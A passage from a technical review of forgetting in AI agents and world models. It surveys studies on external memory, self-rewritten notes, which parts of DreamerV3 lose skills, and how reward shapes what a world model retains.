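| Fixing database queries | 28.5 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Mean | 28.8 | 37.0 | 49.4 | 51.6 |

Keeping past experience in the context accounts for most of the gain. Adding weight updates raised the mean by only 2.2 points, with standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 for the two means, and lowered success on the file tasks. Weight updates helped more when the context also included failed attempts, adding 6.3 points and improving results in all 20 combinations of environment and task order. The update method also matters. Self-distillation, which trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that has seen extra feedback, scored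 27.1% on its own, lower than the model with no adaptation.

These scores measure how much the agent improved on new tasks in the same environment. The main experiments did not test whether it kept its general knowledge. Frozen weights can't lose that knowledge, and clearing the context brings back the original model. The adapter's effects are less certain. In a follow-up with one task order, Mirtaheri and colleagues removed the stored transcripts from agents that had used both methods. With only the adapter left, the agents did worse on the file tasks than the original model, even though the adapter had been trained on those tasks.

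A context can also fill up quickly. When the agent kept failed attempts as well as successful ones and discarded the oldest to make room, its context held, on average, only 6.4 of the 21 earlier repair tasks when it reached the last task. A FIFO buffer loses old experience in the same way, but here the model's weights hold no trace of what was discarded.

An external memory has more room. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested one with an agent that attempted 97 simulated banking tasks four times each. After every attempt, the agent wrote a short rule for later use. Its success rate was 1.6 times that of an agent without the memory when it was told only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times when it also saw the correct actions after a failure. The company that makes the memory system ran the study, and stored rules are unusually useful when the same tasks repeat.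 A different language model also improved when it read the finished memory, so knowledge in an external memory can survive the replacement of the whole model.

Agents with memory can still struggle to learn from experience. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), agents with frozen weights and a lasting memory attempted 120 professional tasks, each with five levels of related work. Even with feedback and one chance to revise, the best agent passed only 47.7% of the 600 levels. This score doesn't isolate forgetting, because some levels may simply be hard and an agent that fails a level can't attempt the next one.

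### What an external memory can lose

A record can stop helping an agent even while it stays in memory. Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, had an agent practise 200 household tasks that involved cleaning an object and putting it somewhere, then 200 that left out the cleaning. The weights were frozen and the old records were still available, but success on the cleaning tasks fell by 5.5 points when the memory held raw records of what the agent did, and by 3.5 points when it held short lessons drawn from them. Old and new records share the same limited context, so a record of a similar task can displace the one the agent needs.

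In the opposite order, raw records from the simpler tasks made the agent 9.5 points worse at the cleaning tasks than practising only the cleaning tasks did. The harm was concentrated in cases the agent could not solve without a memory, where success was 26.1 points lower. A record of taking an object and putting it down leaves out the washing step, and an agent that doesn't already know to wash the object may skip that step too.

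Summaries bring a different risk because many agents keep rewriting them, which can make them faulty. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, using ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples. They chose 19 puzzles that the language model GPT-5.4 had solved without a memory. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions to those same puzzles, revising its notes after each one. After repeated revisions, it solved only about 54% of the puzzles.

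Picking puzzles that the model had already solved may exaggerate the drop, since some of those successes could have been luck. But on a wider set of 33 puzzles, average success over ten runs fell from 58.5% without a memory to 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after ten. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this from catastrophic forgetting, because the set of puzzles never changed. The notes became distorted as the model merged lessons from unrelated puzzles or dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. This resembles generative replay, where each generator learns the previous one's mistakes.

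To find the cause, the team fed the same experience to GPT-5.4 under different rules for updating its notes.

| What the model may do to its notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add new lessons while reading the old ones | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add new lessons without reading the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

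More capable models had the same problem. When four models managed their own memories as coding agents, all of them improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without a memory, peaked at 80%, and fell to 68% after 400 steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40% and then fell to 18%.

A memory of limited size also has to discard things. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, gave an agent room for 30 written skills and deleted the least-used ones when it exceeded that limit. As the agent moved from algebra to geometry and then number theory, new skills displaced older ones. A version that merged similar skills and protected useful ones scored 84.4% on algebra at the end, and the ordinary version scored 82.6%. The test had at most 1,000 problems, so chance could explain the difference. Deleting by frequency of use is still risky for the household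 robot, because it would discard a rarely used note about falling glasses long before one about cushions.

*From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, cites evidence that letting memory grow without restriction harms agents because errors spread through the stored material. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) notes that written memories can become outdated or contradict each other, and proposes storing experience as executable code instead. *LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent forgets less when it groups its records by the underlying procedure before drawing skills from them.

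The results of Hu and colleagues, which seem to favour short lessons, conflict less than they appear to with those of Zhang and colleagues, which favour raw records. Hu and colleagues also found that raw records worked better within a single type of task, cleaning, with 80.5% success against 65.5% for lessons. Lessons did better on those tasks only when the agent had practised the simpler ones first, and only by one point (72.0% against 71.0%). Most of the damage that Zhang and colleagues found came from revising lessons or writing new ones under the influence of old ones. A robot could therefore keep its raw records, write each lesson once from those records, and use lessons mainly in unfamiliar situations. Keeping the records would create the same storage and privacy problems that a replay buffer does.

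## Does falling task performance show that the world model has forgotten?

Falling task performance shows that some part of the agent has got worse, but not which part. Suppose the owner takes the robot back to the kitchen after a year in the living room, and it drops plates. Its world model may wrongly predict how a wet plate slips. Its critic may overestimate how well a careless grip will turn out. Its actor may choose a bad grip even though the model and the critic are still right. Or the encoder may now describe plates in codes that the actor never learned to use.

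The score can also stay high while the predictions get worse. DreamerV3's actor chooses actions using codes of what it has just observed, without using the dynamics predictor's predictions. A well-practised actor can therefore keep stacking plates correctly after the predictor has become wrong about them, at least until the actor trains on new imagined sequences. Liu and colleagues' planning agent uses its model's predictions at every step, but its success still depends on the planner as well as the model.

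Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, found that accurate one-step predictions do not always go along with good control. A task may depend on the model's accuracy in only a few situations, so an agent can do well with a model that is inaccurate elsewhere, or badly with one that is accurate on average but wrong in those situations.

### Testing the parts of DreamerV3 separately

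The ARROW and Continual-Dreamer experiments measured game scores, so they could not show which part of the agent had forgotten. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, a July 2026 paper by Gurp Nijjer, tested the parts separately. DreamerV3 learned four tasks in turn in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds: unlocking a door with a key (DoorKey), crossing a room through a gap in a wall (SimpleCrossing), passing a strip of lava (LavaGap) and finding its way through two rooms (MultiRoom). Scores ran from 0 to 1, and a task counted as retained at 0.6 or more. Each main experiment used three seeds.

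In a shorter test with two tasks and no replay, the score on the first task fell from 0.96 to 0.0, 0.27 and 0.12. With all four tasks and a replay buffer that kept every episode, the agent maintained its performance on DoorKey, LavaGap and MultiRoom in every run, but its score on SimpleCrossing dropped to 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25.

Nijjer also tried freezing one part at a time, without replay. When Nijjer froze the actor after the first task and kept training the world model, the score on that task fell to 0.0, 0.0 and 0.07. The frozen actor was now receiving different codes. Nijjer concludes that the old representations were completely overwritten, but the test does not show this, because an actor that receives unfamiliar codes will fail whether or not the world model still contains the old knowledge.

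With the world model frozen instead, the agent could not learn the second task at all. The actor learns only from sequences that the world model generates, and the frozen model could generate only sequences from the first task. Nijjer ran this version once and ended the run early.

The main tests examined agents trained with the full buffer. They compared each part at the end of training with saved copies from earlier.

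| What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Gap in predicted reward between successful and unrewarded steps of SimpleCrossing, as a fraction of the gap just after learning the task | 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 |
| The same gap, measured on the worsened actor's own recent episodes | 0.87, against 0.90 on selected episodes |
| Average value the critic gave to situations from old tasks | Rose from 0.84 to 0.91 |
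| How well the model told final steps from other steps | 0.95 to 1.0 |
| How strongly a frozen copy of the actor preferred the old actions, given the new codes | −0.25, against 4.5 and 2.7 on more stable tasks |

Nijjer had predicted that the model would forget some rewards, but the first result refuted this. An actor that has got worse visits different places, and the second result showed that the reward predictions remained accurate there too.

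The critic's result is harder to interpret. DreamerV3's critic estimates how much reward the current actor will get, so accurate estimates should fall on a task the actor now fails. They rose instead, which may mean that the critic had begun to overestimate reward. The last row shows that the codes had drifted even with replay. The reward predictor adjusted to the new codes because it kept training, but a frozen actor could not adjust.

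### Restoring the skill from imagination

If the world model still simulated SimpleCrossing accurately, the actor should be able to relearn the game from it. Nijjer froze the final world model and retrained only the actor, using sequences the model generated from stored SimpleCrossing observations. During retraining, the agent acted in the real game only for evaluation. Two methods each had 20,000 updates to reach a score of 0.75.

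The first was DreamerV3's usual reinforcement learning, which failed in all three runs. One run reached 0.84 and then fell to 0.38. Another collapsed to 0 and also ruined performance on a different task. The third never got above 0.57.

In the second method, the actor tried the task in imagination, the model graded each attempt, and the actor learned to imitate the best quarter of the attempts. This succeeded in all three runs within 7,500 updates, raising the scores from 0.38 to 0.85, from 0.66 to 0.92 and from 0.66 to 0.85. Nijjer suggests that an over-optimistic critic may have misdirected the reinforcement learning, but did not test this.

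The recovery is better evidence about the model's dynamics than any of the separate tests, because the actor practised on imagined movements and then succeeded in the real game. However, two of the three actors started at 0.66, which would have counted as retention elsewhere in the paper. Imitation also needs an actor that still succeeds sometimes, so some of the surviving knowledge may have been in the actor.

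Dream rehearsal uses the same method during ordinary training, before a skill decays. After every 2,000 steps on a new task, the actor gets 50 updates on imagined attempts at each earlier task. The world model and critic train as before. Nijjer compared dream rehearsal with imitating successful real episodes from the buffer.

| Method | Final score on SimpleCrossing in three runs |
|---|---|
| Plain replay | 0.35, 0.51, 0.25 |
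| Imitating real episodes | 0.63, 0.68, 0.74 |
| Dream rehearsal | 0.87, 0.75, 0.83 |

With both kinds of imitation, the agent retained all four tasks in every run. Since these methods changed only the actor's training, this is strong evidence that the actor was the weak point. With dream rehearsal, the agent also retained all eight tasks in a longer sequence, though Nijjer did not run plain replay at that length for comparison. Dream rehearsal added about 15% to the computation with four tasks, and the added computation grows with each new task.

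The method depends on how the model grades the imagined attempts. In LavaGap, 99.7% of them ended within the 15 steps the model imagined. The first grading rule kept adding predicted value after the end, so 10% to 38% of the attempts the actor imitated walked into the lava. The corrected rule is

score = 10 × [R > 0.3] + R + γ^H × p_H × V.

R is the sum of the predicted rewards, each discounted by how late it comes and multiplied by the chance that the attempt is still going. The bracket equals 1 if R is above 0.3 and 0 otherwise. H is the number of imagined steps, γ is the discount per step, p_H is the chance that the attempt is still going after H steps, and V is the critic's value for the last situation. An imagined attempt that reaches the goal therefore ranks above one that only looks promising. With this rule, performance on LavaGap was above 0.6 in 95%, 100% and 67% of later evaluations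 in the three runs, up from 27%, 19% and 42%.

### What the tests left out

Nijjer fixed the protocols before running the experiments and reported the predictions that failed. But this is one author's study of small grid worlds, with three seeds and one order of tasks for each sequence length. Runs with the same seed could also differ greatly. The finding that the world model remembers applies only to agents whose buffer keeps supplying old data.

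The reported tests covered rewards, values, the ends of episodes and preferred actions. None examined details that don't affect reward. DreamerV3 also reconstructs images and predicts the next code, but the paper doesn't report its error on either for old tasks. The project page for *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* lists dynamics among what the model retained, but the main evidence is the recovery test, which required only the dynamics relevant to reaching the goal.

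A household robot that earns reward only for putting plates away could pass all of these tests even if its world model had forgotten that a falling glass crashes. The full buffer could help the model remember this because it stores old images as well as old rewards, but whether it would is an open question.

*Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* offers some independent support for distinguishing behaviour from prediction. After plain training on further tasks, its robot model still generated fluent videos of an old task, but its actions failed in the simulator. The paper's video score also covers parts of the image that don't affect success, but it is too coarse to show whether the model retained one small fact.

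### Knowledge can be hidden without being erased

Even a wrong prediction doesn't prove that the model has lost the knowledge behind it. Suppose the robot correctly predicted crash noises of 2 for a glass, 1.5 for a plate and 1 for a mug. If living-room training lowers all three predictions by 1, they are all wrong, but the differences between them stay the same. The robot could then correct all three from one new example of a falling mug. If training instead changes each prediction by a different amount, the robot has to learn each one again.

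In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of change in a language model. They trained it on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B, and then only on facts about new people. When the new answers resembled those for group B, recall of group A collapsed. Recall then partly recovered, although the model never saw group A again, and later declined slowly.

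The collapse came from a shift that moved all the old internal representations in the same direction, towards the new answers. Because the network rescales each representation to a fixed size, a large shift also shrinks the details that distinguish one fact from another. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shift, the collapse disappeared. Once the model had learned the new facts, the shift interfered with those too, and training reversed it. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact built up and caused the lasting loss.

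Another way to look for hidden knowledge is to retrain the model briefly. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of training on a new task. Recovery training at that point brought accuracy back to nearly 100%, and even after training on the new task had ended, it restored accuracy to 96%.

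*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) applies a similar test to robots. Pi0, a large pretrained policy, has a backbone, which processes images and instructions, and an action head, which chooses movements. The researchers took a copy of Pi0 that had just learned a task and replaced either the backbone or the action head with the same part from a copy that had gone on to learn the next task. Replacing the backbone hurt performance more than replacing the action head.

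Pi0's backbone is not a world model, so this is not the reverse of Nijjer's result, although it may look like it. According to the paper, Pi0's score on the old task fell because the action head no longer fitted the changed representations. The frozen DreamerV3 actor had the same problem. Much of the knowledge in the backbone had survived. Starting from the later backbone, Pi0 regained its best score on the old task in 6% to 11% of the original training steps, while a small policy without pretraining needed between 33% and 187%.

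### Better performance with worse predictions

The opposite split can happen too. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with about 7 billion weights to predict what it would observe after an action. They then tested it as an agent in two text-based environments, on household tasks in ALFWorld and science tasks in ScienceWorld.

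In the main experiments, one version of the model earned reward when its prediction resembled the true next observation. A second earned reward for matching an observation from a different moment, so it learned false consequences. A third was rewarded according to a coin flip. The table gives percentages, with success measured over single attempts. In ALFWorld, the agent could choose from a list of possible actions.

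| Training | ALFWorld: correct predictions | ALFWorld: success | ScienceWorld: correct predictions | ScienceWorld: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 11.5 | 36.7 | 0.7 |
| True observations | 57.0 | 37.3 | 71.7 | 1.7 |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3 | 34.6 | 10.1 | 1.1 |
| Random reward | 52.8 | 30.4 | 33.9 | 1.3 |

Training on mismatched targets in ALFWorld made the model's predictions much worse than before any training, yet task success tripled. The ScienceWorld gains are too small to mean much. Across these two comparisons and a third that used self-distillation, prediction accuracy was 15.3 to 61.6 percentage points lower with mismatched targets than with true ones.

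Much of the ALFWorld gain probably came from the agent failing and repeating itself less often. With mismatched training, the agent failed to carry out an action in 14% of steps, down from 63%, and repeated itself in 2%, down from 25%. An untrained agent that often gives invalid commands can improve a lot without learning anything about kitchens. Training on true observations helped a little when the agent had a list of actions. Without the list, the agent trained on true observations succeeded in 9% of attempts, compared with about 14% for each of the other two trained versions.

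The audit did not train agents on a sequence of tasks, so it did not directly test forgetting. The model may also have learned to give false predictions when asked, while retaining some of the true ones. In one ALFWorld episode, the agent trained on mismatched observations reasoned that the microwave wouldn't heat an apple, then used the microwave anyway and completed the task. Still, the results show that a rising success rate is not evidence that an agent's predictions have stayed accurate.

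Success is more informative when it covers many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent which can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. Suppose an agent can pursue any goal made of up to n steps in sequence, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then reveal the probability P of any outcome of any action, with an error of at most

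√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for an outcome that happens half the time. For an outcome with a probability of 1%, the limit is about 0.02, so the agent could treat the outcome as impossible and still meet the standard. The proof also assumes that the agent observes everything, that the rules never change and that it can get from any situation to any other. Richens and colleagues also proved that even perfect choices reveal nothing useful about these probabilities if the agent pursues only immediate outcomes. A high score for putting plates away is therefore weak evidence of what the robot knows about glass.

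### How to measure what the model still knows

To measure forgetting directly, the robot's developers could set aside some kitchen recordings when the robot leaves the room and keep them out of the replay buffer. After the model has trained in the living room, they would compare its predictions with what happened in those recordings. They should report the errors separately for each place and type of event. Similarly, DRAGO maps where its model stayed accurate, and Liu and colleagues kept separate test data for each task.

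A random sample of recordings would probably miss rare events. If a glass falls in two of every million steps, a test set of 10,000 random steps has only a 2% chance of including a fall. Someone therefore has to list the unrewarded facts and collect examples of each before anyone knows which ones the model will forget.

The test should also compare predictions with real observations. DreamerV3's dynamics loss compares a predicted code with the code its own encoder produces. If the encoder stops distinguishing glass from plastic, its codes become easier to predict, and the loss can fall even though the model has forgotten the difference.

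A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal codes, can be more sensitive to a small detail than the error over a whole image. The developers could let the model imagine pushing a glass off the counter, train a probe on some of the imagined codes to tell whether the glass broke, and test it on others. They would have to train a new probe after the agent's time in the living room, since an old one can fail just because the codes have drifted. Training the same kind of probe on an untrained network's codes would show how much of the result comes from the classifier itself.

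If a probe can recognise the glass in codes of real images but can't find the crash in the imagined ones, the encoder still represents the glass, but the dynamics predictor has probably lost the information about what happens when it falls. Brief retraining could then show whether that information is hidden or erased. The developers would retrain the model only on falling plates and mugs, then test it on the glass. They would also need to train a new model on the same examples for comparison, because a model might learn from plates and mugs alone that a falling glass is loud.

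## How can reward influence which facts a world model keeps?

Reward can influence a world model in three ways. It can enter the training loss, so that the model learns to predict reward and little else. It can determine which stored records the model rehearses, or which parts of an observation it has to predict. It also shapes the policy, which determines what the agent experiences.

Suppose the household robot earns reward only for picking up cushions. Its predictions about falling glasses could get worse because errors about glass don't count in the loss, because training rarely uses records of falling glasses, or because the robot no longer goes near glass.

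### Models that predict only reward and value

DreamerV3's loss counts errors across the whole reconstructed image, so the colour of a wall matters to it even if no reward depends on that colour. MuZero, a game-playing agent from DeepMind, never predicts images. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) gives its loss as a sum over imagined steps:

L = Σ_k (policy error + value error + reward error).

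The value is the expected future reward. The policy error measures how much the model's suggested actions differ from those that MuZero chose after searching ahead. Wall colour affects this loss only if it helps to predict the reward, the value or the policy.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, described what such a model has to get right. Let v be a function that assigns a number to every state. A Bellman update recalculates that number for a state s by looking one step ahead:

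new v(s) = average of [r + γ × v(s′)].

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and γ discounts later rewards. The average is over the policy's possible actions and their outcomes. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and functions if they produce the same updates for all of them.

Suppose a hall leads to a blue room on the left and a green room on the right. Both rooms contain the same toys and each has a value of 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The true model predicts the blue room after a left turn, so the update is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. A model that swaps the rooms also gives 9, and so does one that merges them into a single "toy room". All three models are value equivalent here, but only the true one predicts the correct wall colour. If the owner then offers extra reward for tidying the blue room and its value rises to 12, the correct update for a left turn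 becomes 10.8. The swapped model still gives 9 because it predicts the green room, and the merged model can't assign the two rooms different values.

Adding policies and functions leaves fewer equivalent models, until only the true one remains. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, if the policies cover every action, Grimm and colleagues' upper bound on the number of free dimensions is 400 − 40k for k independent functions, which reaches zero only when k is 10. An agent with many different goals therefore has more reason to model the world accurately than one with a single goal. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) similarly proves that, under certain conditions on the goals and rewards, an agent's values are enough to identify the true dynamics.

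An agent can still learn a lot about its environment from reward alone. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) examined an agent without a separate world model in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. The researchers changed one detail of a situation at a time and observed the agent's predicted value. They found that the agent had learned what each achievement requires, what affects health, and that the available reward is finite. These facts all relate to reward, and the test would miss knowledge of details that don't affect value.

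A model trained with a reward-only loss from the start may never learn the wall colours, which is not forgetting. But if a developer pretrains a model on whole images and then switches to a reward-only loss, no term in that loss preserves what the model learned about colour. Later training can overwrite it without raising the loss.

### How accurate is MuZero's model?

MuZero's model is not fully accurate even about reward. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested agents trained to balance a pole, land a spacecraft and play the Atari game *Breakout*. It compared the total reward each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total those actions actually earned. The models were highly accurate over short sequences, but their errors grew with length, even when the actions came from the policy that had gathered the training data.

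Errors were also larger for actions that the agent was unlikely to choose. When He and colleagues tested saved models against policies from different stages of training, each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. That could partly reflect forgetting, but the tests started from situations the current policy reaches, where the model may never have seen the actions an older policy would take. In the spacecraft game and *Breakout*, planning with the model failed completely unless the agent's policy guided the search.

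### Removing image or reward gradients

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) tested how much DreamerV2 depends on each kind of prediction. One version of the agent kept errors in the reconstructed image from changing the model's internal codes, and another did the same for errors in predicted reward. The table compares each version with the full agent on 55 Atari games, counting scores within 5% of each other as ties.

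| Removed signal | Worse | Better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image gradients | 51 | 3 | 1 |
| Reward gradients | 22 | 15 | 18 |

DreamerV2's average score, where 1 is the human world record, fell from 0.25 to 0.01 without image gradients but only to 0.24 without reward gradients. DreamerV2 therefore relied almost entirely on images to learn codes that were good enough for control.

A model trained to predict whole images can still neglect a detail that matters. DreamerV2 did poorly at *Video Pinball*, and Hafner and colleagues suspect this is because the ball occupies a single pixel. The model's images have 4,096 pixels, so an error on the ball hardly changes the loss. A reward signal could help the model keep track of the ball. A household robot's model could likewise fail to predict small splinters of glass, for which the robot earns no reward.

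Later agents have tried to learn without reconstructing images. *MuDreamer* (2024) learns its codes by predicting reward, value, whether the episode continues, and the agent's previous action. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) instead predicts an internal code of the observation. On Crafter, Dreamer-CDP scored 16.2%, about the same as DreamerV3 (14.5%), while MuDreamer scored 7.3%. Removing reward gradients lowered Dreamer-CDP's score to 12.7%, and removing the code prediction lowered it much further, to 3.2%.

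Predicting observations can improve predictions of value. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) reports that a robot model trained to predict both the future state and the value had an average value error of 0.062, compared with 0.084 for a model that predicted only the value. The more accurate model took more than twice as long to run.

### Blocking reward gradients

A developer can close the first route by stopping reward errors from changing the dynamics model. Suppose the model represents glass with one learned number, z = 1, and correctly predicts the noise of a falling glass as 2z = 2. A separate reward predictor estimates reward as u × z, with u = 1, so it estimates a reward of 1 for a glass vase in the living room. The vase earns no reward, so the estimate is too high by 1.

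If the loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.1, one step of ordinary training lowers both u and z to 0.9. The predicted crash drops to 1.8, although no glass has fallen. With a stop-gradient, the reward predictor still uses z as its input, but training treats z as a constant, so only u changes and the predicted crash stays at 2.

DRAGO blocks the gradients from both its reward and value estimates in this way, while TD-MPC, the agent it builds on, does not. DRAGO also uses new reward and value networks for each task, so the stop-gradient protects the dynamics model from the errors these networks make early in training.

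Blocking gradients does not prevent forgetting in general. The crash predictor's prediction for the glass fell by half while it trained on cushions, even though its loss contained no reward. Reward can still determine which data the model trains on. DRAGO's generator imitates the states and actions that earlier policies produced while pursuing reward, so past rewards influence what the model rehearses.

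In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) blocked task-reward gradients while agents explored under 24 internal rewards, such as rewards for novelty. The resulting models still differed greatly in how well they supported later tasks, because each internal reward led the agent to gather different experience.

### Choosing which observations to predict

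Language agents that learn by reinforcement learning receive a new observation after every action, but ordinary training uses only the reward. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, introduced PaW, which also trains the agent's language model to predict the next observation. PaW limits this extra training in three ways:

- It uses only the 75% of steps where the agent was least certain what to do, on the grounds that routine actions teach the model little.
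- It ignores tokens to which the model already gives a probability above 0.2, and reduces the influence of very unlikely ones, which may be random product codes.
- It multiplies the prediction loss by 1 minus the agent's average reward as a fraction of the maximum, so the loss fades as the agent succeeds.

The table shows the success rates, in percent, of a model with 1.5 billion weights on household tasks in ALFWorld and shopping tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

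| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 70.0 | 60.6 |
| PaW | 77.9 | 68.6 |
| PaW without the fading weight | 75.5 | 67.0 |
| PaW with ordinary prediction loss | 68.5 | 57.2 |
| PaW with mismatched observations | 72.2 | 61.2 |

The agent did worse with the ordinary prediction loss than with reward alone, so the treatment of noisy tokens matters. Mismatched observations gave little benefit, whereas in Che and colleagues' experiments they helped ALFWorld success almost as much as true ones. The difference may be that PaW's agents were also learning from task reward, which already teaches them to give valid commands.

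These choices could make forgetting worse. Suppose the model gives the word "shatters" a probability of 0.9 after a glass falls. Later training could reduce that to 0.2 before PaW's loss responded. If a token has probability p, the ordinary loss raises the model's score for it with strength 1 − p, while PaW's loss raises it with strength p × (1 − p). At p = 0.01, these strengths are 0.99 and about 0.01, so PaW's loss does little to restore a fact the model has almost completely forgotten.

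The fading weight adds to the problem because it reaches zero when the robot succeeds at every cushion task, and the model then stops learning to predict observations from those attempts. If a glass falls during a routine movement, PaW may also discard that step because the agent was confident about its action. Lu and colleagues' main comparisons measure task success, so they don't show whether any of this happens.

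*Model What Matters* (Ran, Chen and colleagues, 2026) selects parts of each observation instead of whole steps. Its method, DGS-WM, divides an observation into sentences or sections of a web page. It scores each part by how likely the agent's actual next response would be if that part replaced the whole observation. The world model learns to predict only the parts that score more than half a standard deviation above the average, and it trains less on parts it already predicts well.

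Suppose the robot reads "The cushion is on the floor", "A glass has shattered" and "The television is on", then decides to pick up the cushion. If these sentences score −1, −2 and −3, the threshold is about −1.6, and only the cushion sentence becomes a training target. The robot can still read all three when it chooses an action.

The table compares reward-only training with two methods that add observation prediction, ECHO and DGS-WM. ECHO uses whole observations. The question scores are the percentage of answers that are exactly correct, and the shopping scores are success rates.

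| Model and task | Reward only | With ECHO | With DGS-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion weights, one-step questions | 44.6 | 44.3 | 45.8 |
| 1.7 billion weights, multi-step questions | 18.9 | 17.7 | 22.1 |
| 1.7 billion weights, shopping | 37.8 | 40.4 | 43.2 |
| 8 billion weights, one-step questions | 45.9 | 48.8 | 50.1 |
| 8 billion weights, multi-step questions | 35.8 | 38.2 | 40.5 |
| 8 billion weights, shopping | 43.8 | 45.0 | 47.2 |

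DGS-WM scored highest in every row, but some of its leads are less impressive than they look. With the smaller model, more than half of its lead over ECHO on multi-step questions comes from one test with only 125 questions, where 12 more correct answers raised its four-test average by 2.4 points.

These scores also don't show how the model's predictions of the excluded sentences changed. DGS-WM selects sentences based only on the agent's next response, so it can miss a fact that matters several steps later. The selection also depends on the current policy. If the robot has learned to ignore broken glass, a sentence about it will do little to explain the robot's next action, so DGS-WM will tend to leave that sentence out.

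### Replaying rewarded or surprising events

Reward can also influence which records training draws from a replay buffer. Suppose 10% of the records contain reward and training draws each of them ten times as often as an unrewarded record. Rewarded records then make up about 53% of the training samples, and the model trains on each unrewarded record, including those of falling glasses, only about half as often as under uniform sampling. If the chance of drawing a record is proportional to its reward, the model never trains on the unrewarded ones again.

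This extra emphasis on reward may not help the agent much. In the Continual-Dreamer experiments, drawing high-reward episodes more often did no better than drawing episodes at random.

Replaying surprising events more often could protect unrewarded facts. In the earlier example, uniform sampling picked one of 20 falling-glass records about once in 500,000 draws. If the model forgot what happens to a falling glass, and its error on those records rose to 1,000 times the average, sampling in proportion to error would pick one about once in 500 draws. But the system would have to keep its error estimates up to date, which Kessler and colleagues' version did not do.

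Which experiences the robot replays also depends on how it measures surprise. If surprise is the error in predicted value, a falling glass that doesn't affect reward will never count as surprising, however badly the model predicts the crash. If surprise is the error in predicting the whole image, the robot may keep replaying a flickering television that it can never learn to predict.

Dreamer-CDP's comparison includes a 2023 agent by Kauvar and colleagues that favours replaying records its model predicts badly or has rarely trained on. This agent had the highest Crafter score in the comparison, 19.4%. The result shows such replay can help an agent learn a single game, but it doesn't measure forgetting.

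### Should a world model drop irrelevant details?

The best argument for dropping details is that a model's capacity is limited. Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with models trained to predict every change of state, using the same randomly gathered data for both. The value-equivalent models led to better policies in every setting they tested, especially when the models were small. Grimm and colleagues also proved that a model trained to predict everything can miss an exact value-equivalent solution even when it has the capacity to represent one.

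The results for language agents fit this argument. In Ran and colleagues' experiments, ECHO lowered the average score on questions only in models with fewer than 2 billion weights, and predicting whole observations always raised it in models with 3 billion or more. Distraction may therefore be a smaller problem for large models.

The argument against dropping details is that rewards change. The owner may later ask the robot to protect the glasses or sweep up after an accident. A model that had dropped the unrewarded facts about broken glass would then have to relearn them instead of using them immediately.

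Keller and colleagues' results give this some support. They took world models built without task reward, added new reward and policy networks, and trained the agents on Craftax Classic, a version of Crafter. After 500,000 steps, the best agent scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. However, the best agent had already explored the game for 5 million steps, so some of its advantage came from extra experience.

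An agent can also use reward to evaluate predictions without limiting what the model learns to predict. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate world model on the full text of the next observation. For each of several possible actions, the world model predicts what would happen and a critic estimates the chance of success afterwards. These estimates then help train the policy. For example, opening a cabinet may reveal a long list of objects irrelevant to the task. The world model learns to predict the list, but the list need not affect the critic's estimate.

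On ALFWorld, agents trained this way succeeded in 87.5% of attempts, compared with 63.5% for the same reinforcement learning without a world model. On ScienceWorld, the rates were 52.9% and 39.3%. The world model trains only on the results of actions the agent carried out, so a robot's world model would still learn nothing new about glass if the robot never went near any.

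## Does narrow, reward-directed experience cause more forgetting than broad data?

A robot that earns reward for picking up cushions spends most of its time near cushions. Its world model then trains mostly on cushions, even if its loss counts every detail of every image. This is the main reason to expect a deployed agent to forget more than a model that trains on a broad collection of data. The argument has four steps:

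1. Reward narrows the range of situations the agent visits.
2. The world model does not rehearse facts about situations the agent no longer visits.
3. Training keeps changing the weights that those facts share with everything else.
4. Facts that make no difference to reward therefore decay first.

The first three steps are plausible but need qualifying, and the fourth doesn't quite follow from them.

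### How reward narrows experience

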